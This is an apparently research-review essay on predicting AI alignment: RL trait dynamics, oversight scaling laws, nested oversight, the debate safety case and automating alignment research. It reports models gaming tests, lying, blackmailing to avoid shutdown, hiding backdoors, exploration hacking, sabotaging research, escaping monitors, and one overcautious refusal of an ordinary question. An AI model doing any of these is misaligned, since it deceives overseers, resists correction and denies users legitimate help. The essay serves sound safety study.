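In one common kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) derives how quickly a behaviour should spread under this kind of training. If π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and g is how much better those answers score than the others, the odds of the behaviour grow at a rate proportional to:

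g × π × (1 − π)

For the same advantage g, a behaviour found in 1% of answers therefore spreads about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them. The rarer behaviour may seem harmless for a long time and then grow quickly. A behaviour that never appears cannot spread, even if it would score well.

Beam's developers applied this equation to the model as it stood before reinforcement learning to predict reward gains, then compared the predictions with the results of 318 training runs. They estimated the equation's one constant from a single run and reused it for the others. Combining a behaviour's advantage with its initial frequency improved their predictions. This was a real forecast that could have failed. But the comparison covered gains on principles the developers were deliberately rewarding, which are easier to predict than changes in a trait nobody has thought to measure.

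A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which in biology relates a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success. In a toy system, the researchers held the reward fixed and varied only how common a trait was at first and how strongly it correlated with good actions. Traits that accompanied good actions became more common, as the equation predicted. If an AI judge rewards only accuracy, but a model's accurate answers also happen to be its most flattering, training could therefore make the model more flattering.

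Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper is by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Apollo reports verifying the framework empirically across several reinforcement learning set-ups. Verifying that the measured pressures account for a change in a trait is useful, but it is a weaker test than predicting the change before training begins.

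An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests the more specific hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose each task provides 100 practice attempts. A trick that works on only one task gets 100 attempts, however many tasks the developer adds. But a general habit of working out what the grader checks can be practiced on every task, so with 1,000 tasks it gets 100,000 attempts.

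The hypothesis requires reward-seeking to earn more reward than the alternatives on average and to carry over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. In simulations that met both conditions, more variety made reward-seeking more likely to dominate, and the rarer it was at the start, the more variety this took. The model simplifies heavily, for example by classifying every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and its author recommends testing it on small language models in which researchers can measure each quantity.

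If the prediction is right, adding variety to training may not remove reward-seeking. Developers often add it so that a model cannot rely on a shortcut that works in only a few situations, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that correctly guesses what each grader will reward will score well on the new tasks too. The toy model suggests that added variety could even encourage reward-seeking.

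The o3 experiment compared earlier and later stages of one run without changing how varied the tasks were, so it does not test this prediction.

Researchers could test the prediction directly by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task until they stopped improving, then measuring reward-seeking with the invented documents. The prediction would fail if the copies trained on more kinds of task did not side more with the grader. Researchers could repeat the test with a single AI judge instead of a separate program for each task. By the same reasoning, that judge might encourage reward-seeking more, because anything a model learned on one task about what the judge rewards would help it score well on all the others.

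## Extrapolating from today's models to superhuman ones

Experiments on debate, weak-to-strong training and AI feedback have mostly used tasks whose answers researchers already knew. Forecasting how oversight will work on superhuman systems requires extrapolating beyond the models tested. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to do this by measurement in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They plotted how well models oversee each other against the models' general capability, then extrapolated the trends.

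### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player rated 400 points below the opponent wins about 9% of games. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, puts the best chess program of 2024 at 3643 and the highest rating any human has reached at 2882. At those ratings, the program should win about 98.8% of games against the human.

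Engels and colleagues had fourteen language models play four games, both as overseers and as adversaries trying to defeat the oversight. They used the results to rate each model in each role in each game, then compared these ratings with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They used the Chatbot Arena rating as a measure of general ability.

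They expected skill at any game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and then level off when no better play is possible. Skill at a simple counting game followed this pattern, levelling off once the strongest models had found the winning strategy.

| Game | The overseer's task | As adversaries become more capable | As overseers become more capable | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
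|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one secret killer by discussion and voting | They improve | They improve faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after three rounds of argument | Little change | They improve | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | A reviewer looks for a fault planted in a program | They improve quickly | They barely improve | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | Little change | They improve | 9.4% |

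Debate's 51.7% is little better than chance, because a judge who guesses will be right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher score overstates its advantage over them. The main results come from 20 questions in TruthfulQA, a set based on common misconceptions. A more capable judge is more likely to know the answers already, so the judges' improvement may not be due to debate.

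The backdoor game shows how a fitted line can mislead. The adversary has to change a program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output on one input of the adversary's choosing. It loses if it cannot produce a working backdoor in five attempts, or if the reviewer flags the program. More capable adversaries won much more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no better at fooling the reviewer.

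Suppose a weak adversary produces a working backdoor 20% of the time and half of these escape notice, so it wins 10% of games. A stronger adversary that succeeds 80% of the time, with half still escaping notice, wins 40%. Even an adversary that succeeds every time would win only 50% unless it also got better at hiding backdoors. A straight line through the first two results would keep rising past that limit. It also would not predict a sudden improvement in concealment, because it reflects only how often adversaries produce working backdoors.

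### Nested oversight

A weak overseer may do better if it does not have to supervise a very strong system directly. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to supervise a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier but also adds opportunities to fail.

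Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating, both as an overseer and as the system being overseen, and overseers have a 400-point advantage in the game when the two sides are equally capable. Suppose also that the target system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
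|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work best, and raise the chance of success from 9% to 33%. Without the 400-point advantage, a single step would be best, with a success rate of 1%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best for any gap when the two sides' ratings rise equally fast and neither has an advantage at equal ability, so nesting oversight does not help in such games. They recommend designing oversight so that it favours the overseer from the start and extra ability helps the overseer more than the adversary.

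The success rates at a 400-point gap already assume the best number of steps. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team's summary post, reports that success falls to almost zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, although the paper shows debate levelling off near 50% because of guessing. Even if oversight of each new generation of AI had a 90% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of the first seven succeeded would be below half.

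### What the extended lines assume

The 14 models had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a maximum gap of 274 points. The success rates at a 400-point gap are therefore forecasts that assume the fitted lines stay straight. Engels and colleagues say that the Arena rating is an imperfect measure of general ability. It would be a worse measure for superhuman systems, because voters who could not tell which answer was better would vote on style.

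Nested oversight needs stronger assumptions. The calculation assumes that each step is independent, but a subtle mistake in one overseer could carry over to every later model. It also assumes that a stronger model becomes trustworthy once its overseer wins the game. Identifying the killer in Mafia does not change the killer's aims, so someone still has to show that successful supervision produces a model fit to supervise the next.

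Engels and colleagues also prompted the adversaries to play a deceptive role rather than training them to deceive. A model trained over many games might find tactics that none of these models tried.

This forecast is still more useful than most in the field because it gives numbers for stated conditions, and researchers can test it by having newer, higher-rated models play the same four games. If the newer models' results fell far from the lines, nobody should trust those lines at a gap of 1,000 points.

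### Whether behaviour changes past human level

Irving expects a "phase shift" in behaviour as systems pass human level, a more serious break than a change in the slope of a trend, because all the available data come from systems that people can still supervise. Nobody knows which way behaviour will shift. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving recalls disagreeing about this with Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would still behave well when scaled up.

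One of Irving's reasons is the Go program that learns bad habits from a fixed, weak opponent. Another comes from the development of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. According to Irving, one version reached an apparently superhuman Elo rating by playing against itself and its earlier versions, then lost badly to a human. The developers could correct the program because a strong human player was available to expose the problem. Oversight ratings also come from games among a pool of models, but there is no superhuman overseer to check them against.

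Go is good evidence that scores can mislead, but weaker evidence for a break at human level, because a player can overfit to a weak opponent at any level of skill. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues saw a model learn to impersonate its judge on mathematics problems with known answers. Researchers can therefore study this failure now, even if they cannot tell how severe it will be in stronger systems.

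Debate is a more direct example of missing evidence. Irving says that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, rebuttals made no measurable difference, possibly because of this limit in the models rather than because of how debate works. The 2018 debate about counting primes takes 40 rounds. If models cannot sustain 40 rounds, researchers cannot use them to test whether such a debate would help a judge, or whether a dishonest debater would learn to exploit its length.

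Jan Leike makes the opposing case in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Leike argues that people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. People could still read and understand that model's work, and the model could then help align stronger systems. Leike expects this model to emerge through many small improvements to existing models, so safeguards can improve along with them.

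The best evidence for this view comes from 2025. Early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning cheated on tests and lied, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic. By November, AI auditors were finding much less misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's newest model than in those released in May, and models from OpenAI and Google had improved too. Fairly simple additions to training almost eliminated one group of failures, which included blackmail. The fixes that Anthropic's agents found on small models also carried over to somewhat larger ones.

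*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also assumes that AI capabilities will grow without large, sudden jumps, so developers can test their methods as they go. It cites research in which a model's error at predicting text fell smoothly as computation grew by a factor of a million. But even if a model's ability grows smoothly, a judge's accuracy could fall sharply when the model discovers a single trick that the judge cannot detect.

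Irving accepts that better models probably generalise better, but thinks developers rely on this too much. In 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow model had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but it readily wrote racist poems after its developers taught it to write poetry. In 2026, a far more capable Claude model treated Irving's ordinary question about a rental contract as a possible cyberattack. This failure is much milder, which partly supports the view that better models generalise better.

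Leike says that alignment research is still in "easy mode" because people can understand what models produce. If people could no longer understand it, developers would be improving a score they could neither inspect nor fully trust. Anthropic's oversight research made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for success.

This last admission weakens the plan to hand alignment research over to AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that such research includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so even an AI that is not trying to sabotage the work could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong. A reply to Leike's post adds that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they cannot correct each other as independent research groups do. Leike suggests having models replicate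 surprising results many times, but replication by similar models would not catch a shared error.

The evidence from 2025 is therefore strong for the next few generations of models and weak for systems whose work nobody can check. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) rates arguments from generalisation as only moderately strong because developers have to reason by analogy from models they can check to models they cannot check, which may deliberately interfere with the experiments.

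Mistakes about alignment may also be harder to correct than mistakes about capability. Irving imagines that each kind of mistake ruins one in five superhuman models. Developers notice when a training method fails to make a model capable and try again, but they may not get another attempt if the method produces a capable model that takes control.

### What a proof assumes about stronger systems

Theorems about debate are not stated in terms of human-level ability, so they apply to any superhuman system that meets their assumptions. UK AISI uses the term "asymptotic guarantee" for an argument that if a system performs well enough in training, it must be approximately aligned.

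Researchers who rely on a theorem about an oversight method must predict whether its assumptions will hold, instead of predicting a model's behaviour directly. Greater capability can make some of those assumptions fail. A stronger model might plan to hide its abilities from its trainers, which a weak model cannot do. People who can judge the last step of a debate about a contract may be unable to judge a step that depends on an idea no person has ever had. A phase shift could therefore make a theorem's assumptions false even though its proof remains valid.

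According to *The Sweet Lesson*, Irving suggested in a talk that researchers combine theory and experiment. They would use theory to work out how a method behaves in the limit, given enough computation and data, then run experiments to check whether real training meets the theory's conditions, such as whether learning has converged.

### The debate safety case

Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving applied this idea in UK AISI's 2025 safety case sketch. A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. The sketch gives the argument a developer could make if research filled certain gaps, and it was the first to rely mainly on theory about training rather than on tests of a finished model.

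The imagined system is a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, sends back a paper, and is then reset. Debate trains it to give correct answers. The argument has four main claims, which rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | What the developer must show | Evidence in the sketch |
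|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has produced debaters that play close to the best possible strategy | Debaters of realistic size can play this well | Proof |
| | Training has settled down | Experiment: rewards stop rising and answers look reasonable |
| | Training can find this strategy in a realistic time | Weak: a proof about much simpler games |
| | Failure to explore is the main remaining danger | Neither: the authors call it mostly a hunch |
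| | The debaters have explored enough | Neither: nobody knows how to guarantee this |
| 2. Debaters that play this well are nearly always right | Debate reaches nearly the same answers as an exhaustive debate | Proof |
| | An exhaustive debate leads to the truth | Theoretical argument |
| | Human judgements, and the model that imitates them, are accurate enough | Experiment |
| | Small errors do not change the result | Neither: left blank |
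| 3. The error rate stays low during use | Training continues and corrects any drift | Checks that this training works as intended |
| 4. A few errors cannot cause a disaster | Sabotage takes more bad actions than the system can get away with | Expert analysis and a calculation |

The "exhaustive debate" is a hypothetical process that follows every possible argument and counterargument, with a human judgement at the end of each. No one could run it in practice, so the proof has to show that an ordinary debate gives nearly the same answers. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time. The first theorem for that method turned out to be wrong, so even the part of the case that rests on proof was unsound at first.

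An exhaustive debate could also reach a false conclusion. A debater might use a word in different senses in two subclaims, so that each looks true by itself. Cross-examination would catch this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it. Conversely, a researcher's sense that a project is promising may be correct but impossible to defend step by step.

### Exploring enough and converging

The biggest gap is in the first claim. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries, so a model can prevent training from reinforcing a high-reward strategy by deliberately avoiding it. This is called exploration hacking. Suppose Bob could expose one of Alice's errors but never does, because he does not want people to learn about it. Alice keeps winning, rewards stop rising and training appears to have converged, but the stable pattern the debaters have reached is not the one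 the theorem describes.

UK AISI suggests several ways to detect this. Developers could hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she had not left better strategies untried. They could also use the best of many answers from a trusted model as the minimum the trained model should achieve. Bob could defeat the first test by continuing to hold back, and the second becomes less informative as the trained model moves further ahead of the trusted one. UK AISI expects that a real guarantee will require new methods for examining a model's internal workings.

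Training might also fail to converge for ordinary reasons. The only support for the claim that it can reach the best strategy in a realistic time is a result about games small enough to write out as a table, and debates between language models are too large for that. In the one published attempt to train prover-estimator debate, the models learned almost nothing, and the theoretical limits on learning from a fallible judge appeared after the sketch. Neither rules out success with larger models or better methods, but convergence currently has less support than the existence of good debaters, which is easier to prove.

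### Living with a small error rate

The fourth claim relies on the system needing many bad actions to do serious harm. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad. If sabotage requires 30 bad actions, the chance of reaching that number is less than one in a million, but if it requires only five, the chance is about 97%. The argument therefore depends on an expert estimate of how many bad actions sabotage requires, and that number could fall as the system becomes more capable.

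Errors might not be independent either. A system with an average error rate of 1% could behave perfectly in 99 runs and sabotage every step of the hundredth. Frequent retraining is supposed to cut such a run short, but this works only if debate detects the sabotage. As a further check, the developer would hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed them all.

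None of this works where a single mistake could be catastrophic, which UK AISI says will probably be the case for the most dangerous superhuman systems. The hope is to use an early, carefully contained system for research on aligning later ones. This is close to Leike's plan and is also a form of nested oversight. Irving and Leike therefore agree more about the next step than about how much evidence it requires.

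*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. There, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers tend to write one to justify a system they have already built. The criticism only partly fits the debate sketch, which includes training, deployment and continued correction. But the sketch starts from a chosen method and sets out what would make it safe. Of its three threats, it works through only the false research paper in detail, leaving malicious code and escape from the data centre to similar arguments.

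Buhl and her co-authors say that the case is not strong with current techniques. But it does point to measurements that would help extend it to stronger systems. Researchers could train increasingly capable models to hold back in debates and see whether the proposed tests still detect it. They could also measure how often people judge a debate's final step correctly as the debaters improve. If the detection rate or the judges' accuracy fell steadily as capability rose, developers would have a warning that the theorem was about to stop applying, even if the debaters' scores were still rising.

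## Why laboratories and institutes choose proof or experiment

Researchers divide their effort between proofs and experiments mainly according to how closely they think today's models resemble the future ones they worry about. If the resemblance is close, a method that works now will probably keep working, and testing it is the quickest way to improve it. If not, they need another way, such as proof, to learn about systems that do not exist yet.

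### Why the companies rely on experiments

Shah and Farquhar write that Google DeepMind's safety team is now "fully in the midgame" and concentrates more on getting its methods into production. The team used to prefer ideas that might work on superintelligence. It avoided working on the immediate needs of Gemini, Google's main family of models, because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think improvements to current models have a good chance of carrying over to the systems that will speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. They also want to be ready in case near-future versions of Gemini do that research themselves.

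They give these reasons for their work on aligning Gemini, which is separate from their work on oversight. The oversight group still hopes to align superhuman systems, and most of its effort goes into unpublished experiments on debate. One of its published experiments tested people checking facts in AI answers. Evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot, but when they also saw the AI's reasoning and confidence, they could trust it too much and become less accurate. The proofs about debate treat human judgement as a black box, so they could not have predicted this.

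Experiments also give researchers a clear signal to abandon a method, which theorists rarely get. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, had concentrated on sparse autoencoders. They moved most of their effort elsewhere after the technique gave mainly negative results on practical tasks.

But the easiest experiments may not be the ones that matter. Shah and Farquhar say that projects to evaluate alignment are usually either important or tractable, but not both. Automated audits are easy to run, but it is unclear whether they are relevant to the worst risks. A test that could catch a model deliberately deceiving its examiners would be very valuable, but Shah and Farquhar consider it nearly intractable.

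In a 2023 talk, Leike gave a more general reason for building prototypes and measuring them, that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Football fans can tell who won a match they could never have played in, and shoppers can choose a good phone without knowing how to build one. Leike believes this also applies to alignment research, so people could train AI to do the research and then check its results. In one early experiment, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques.

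Leike planned to build on this in stages. People would train an assistant on tasks they can check, use it to help them check harder tasks, and train the next assistant on those. It is hard to know when to trust the assistant. Leike worried that a model might learn to recognise tasks its supervisors couldn't check and stop doing what they intended on those tasks.

Obfuscated arguments are an exception to Leike's principle because they are easy to write and very hard to check. The plan therefore depends on how much of alignment research is easier to check than to produce.

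### Resolution's bet on theory

Irving and others founded Resolution, originally called Sequent, in 2026. The founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn using a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory. Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work there. The founders hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

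Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that is its only funder so far. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The money will pay for researchers, the use of AI models, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs.

Resolution's founders call most of the companies' methods "essentially reactive". These methods work, but they give little insight into whether or when they will fail. Resolution wants grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. Those grounds could come from a better scientific account of how neural networks learn, or from a guarantee that a training method such as debate becomes acceptably safe with enough time and data. The founders don't expect to prove such a guarantee for real neural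 networks, so they plan to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then look for ways to make real training fit those assumptions more closely.

They know of no single approach that is very likely to succeed, so they are backing several, including complexity theory, learning theory and game theory. They expect each field to fill gaps in the others. For example, learning theory might show whether training can produce models that debate in the way the proofs about debate assume.

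The founders considered joining a company, which would have given them access to its models and training methods. They stayed independent partly because outsiders can speak more freely if the research finds only obstacles. They also thought urgent work on current models would draw them away from theory. The change in emphasis at Google DeepMind suggests that such work does have this effect, although Shah and Farquhar give a reasoned case for the change.

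Irving wants Resolution to value obstacles as much as solutions, as complexity theorists do. Some of the best-known results in complexity theory show that whole families of techniques cannot settle a question. One of these obstacles, relativization, also prevents several powerful proof systems from working when human judgement is a black box. Such a result could keep companies from investing in an oversight method that was bound to fail.

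### Three ways to learn about future systems

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving describes three ways to "buy the future", or learn in advance about systems that nobody has built.

Companies mostly study the strongest models they have. This gives them evidence about real systems, but those systems are not superhuman, and people can still supervise most of what they do. Irving expects systems to behave differently as they pass human level, so he trusts this evidence less than the companies do.

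Researchers can also design a small experiment around a problem they expect to meet later, as in weak-to-strong training. But the small version may leave out something important, as the failure on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests.

Theorists can write down a mathematical model of a superhuman system, give the system any ability they like, and work out what would happen, but the model may be wrong. For about a year, the published theorem on prover-estimator debate relied on a definition of stability that did not support it.

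Irving would like to combine the last two methods. He suggests a simple mathematical model of training, in which a system learns from human text, writes new training data for itself, learns from that, and repeats. The mathematical model should reproduce effects that experimenters have already seen. In one, called emergent misalignment, training a model to write insecure code also leads it to do things like praise dictators. If the mathematical model could not reproduce such effects, researchers would know it was missing something. Reproducing them would be a better test than most alignment theories have faced, though a model that passed could still fail to predict new effects.

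Irving thinks companies do little theory because experiments have worked so well for them. Machine learning has advanced through experiment for decades, and researchers keep getting encouraging results. He says that companies were once somewhat dismissive of theory and now say they want it, but still do very little for cultural and historical reasons.

This is less true of Google DeepMind than of the other companies. Its researchers helped develop prover-estimator debate and have proved that any generally competent agent must learn a model of its world. But even there, theory is a small part of oversight work.

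An obvious objection to theory is that it has had little effect on practice. Resolution's founders largely concede this, writing that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. They also think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, which leaves little time to do better.

Irving answers that few people have tried. He hopes progress requires a good definition, which might take six months or a year, rather than decades of deep mathematics. He is also encouraged by physics, where engineers can predict how a steel beam will bend without modelling its atoms. A theory of alignment might likewise not need the details of a neural network.

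People trust the theory of beams because it has correctly predicted the behaviour of many real beams. Alignment theory has very few such successes, so the comparison with physics is hopeful. Its lack of influence so far is only weak evidence against it, since companies can manage today's models without it. Debate, which began as a proposal backed by a theorem, comes closest to a counterexample because Google DeepMind has since used it to train a capable model. But those debates left out the step-by-step narrowing on which the proofs depend.

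### Which research AI can take over

Both sides expect AI to do much of the research, and each has a reason to think its own kind will be easier to automate.

Irving's argument for theory is that a computer can check a proof. An AI learning to prove theorems therefore gets a clear and reliable reward, which is the kind models learn best from. When Resolution launched, its founders pointed to the recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry, as a sign of what AI could do. By November, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) described AI as solving extremely complex mathematical problems "at a remarkable clip".

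Resolution's founders want to use proofs to filter the many ideas that AI will produce, then test the remaining ideas with experiments. A flawed idea would therefore have to pass two quite different tests.

AI can also automate experiments that have a clear score. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described agents that each tried to fix one of ten known problems in small open models. These included deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. The work on each problem went as follows:

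1. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research, and each proposed a training method.
2. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
3. Each agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five safety tests. A method that damaged the model's general abilities did not count.
4. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

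The best methods closed between 26% (on flattery) and 96% (on reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect ones. They also improved results on a safety test that the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

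The agents' main advantage, however, was that they could test and revise their ideas, which the human researchers could not do. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests and agents search for methods that pass them. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so people may add little by proposing starting ideas. The monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

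A revised version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The study also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, offers a more useful distinction than the one between theory and experiment. He sorts research by how people evaluate it:

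- **"Number-go-up" research** succeeds if a score improves. The agents' work on the ten problems belongs here.
- **Normal science** requires more judgement, but people have well-tested ways of checking it. Carlsmith includes mathematics as well as most experiments.
- **Conceptual research** has no decisive experiment or proof, so people can only think about whether it is right. Philosophy is an example.

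On this view, a proof about debate and an experiment on debate are both fairly easy to check. The hard part is the conceptual question of whether we can learn anything about a superhuman system from either one.

Trying to write the 2025 proof for prover-estimator debate in Lean would probably have exposed the error. But a proof checker can't determine how many important questions have stable arguments, or whether stability is the right requirement. Similarly, a scoring server can calculate the performance gap recovered, but it can't show whether a method that scores well would help people supervise a superhuman system. A proof checker is much harder to trick than a scoring server, though an AI could still prove a true theorem that has no bearing on safety.

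The errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear would arise mainly in this conceptual part, where tasks have no clear criteria for success. Training an AI on human approval of such work teaches it to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will be the ones people are least likely to notice.

A safety assessment can be far too confident even if every experiment behind it is sound given its assumptions. Suppose ten experiments each have a 10% chance of wrongly showing that a dangerous model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption and are wrong only when it is false, the chance is 10%. AI systems doing the research would make such overconfidence harder to spot, because copies of one model tend to share assumptions and can produce far more papers than people could read.

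Choosing what to measure is another. People invented the measure called "performance gap recovered", and agents have only tried to increase it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually propose their own measures. A hidden flaw in one of those measures would affect all later work that relied on it.

Scientists in most fields correct such mistakes through further research. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory persuaded the field otherwise. In alignment, the experiment that exposes the mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

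This argument applies to theory as well as experiment. Irving co-wrote it, and Resolution's founders cite it when they say they are not confident that automation will work in time. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks researchers could first automate the work that experiments or proofs can check, then use the extra labour to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual work. His plan depends on models' good behaviour carrying over from work that people can check to work that they can't. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing this with research problems solved after a model's training data ends, because people can check its answers against solutions it was not trained on.

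### Whether AI has research taste

If AI had good research taste, it could help choose the definitions and tests as well as work on them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

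Agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only revised scores that the researchers felt strongly about. Keeping only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points raised it to an estimated 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so even this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Most other models were closer to 50%, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then leading models on general tests of AI agents.

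These results show that general ability does not guarantee agreement with safety researchers. They are weaker evidence about taste, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Experts disagreed on nearly a quarter of the pairs even after Baig and colleagues had removed the closest calls, and they may have agreed on the wrong answer for some of the others.

Tests in other fields have had mixed results. Hall and Myers cite broader analyses in which AI's taste in experiments exceeded a human expert baseline. In their own test, they compared models' ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

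*IdeaTaste* (2026) used an approach close to the one Bowkis and colleagues propose. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published in 2026. The models identified the topics that people went on to study but rarely the specific approaches they took. When experts rated proposals without knowing who had written them, they gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the models had not found good ideas that people missed.

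*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes another test, in which models chose between two ways to continue a long research or engineering task. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. That number is similar to the top score on TASTE, but the performance is considerably better, because the model had to choose correctly twice, with the options in both orders. A model that guessed each time would score about 25%.

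None of these tests shows whether AI can choose a good mathematical definition, which Resolution's founders suggest may be the hardest part of mathematics. Researchers could test this by showing models rival definitions of a concept such as stability, taken from work published after the models' training data ends. The models would predict which definitions later led to useful theorems, and experimenters could check whether those definitions also predicted how real debates turned out.
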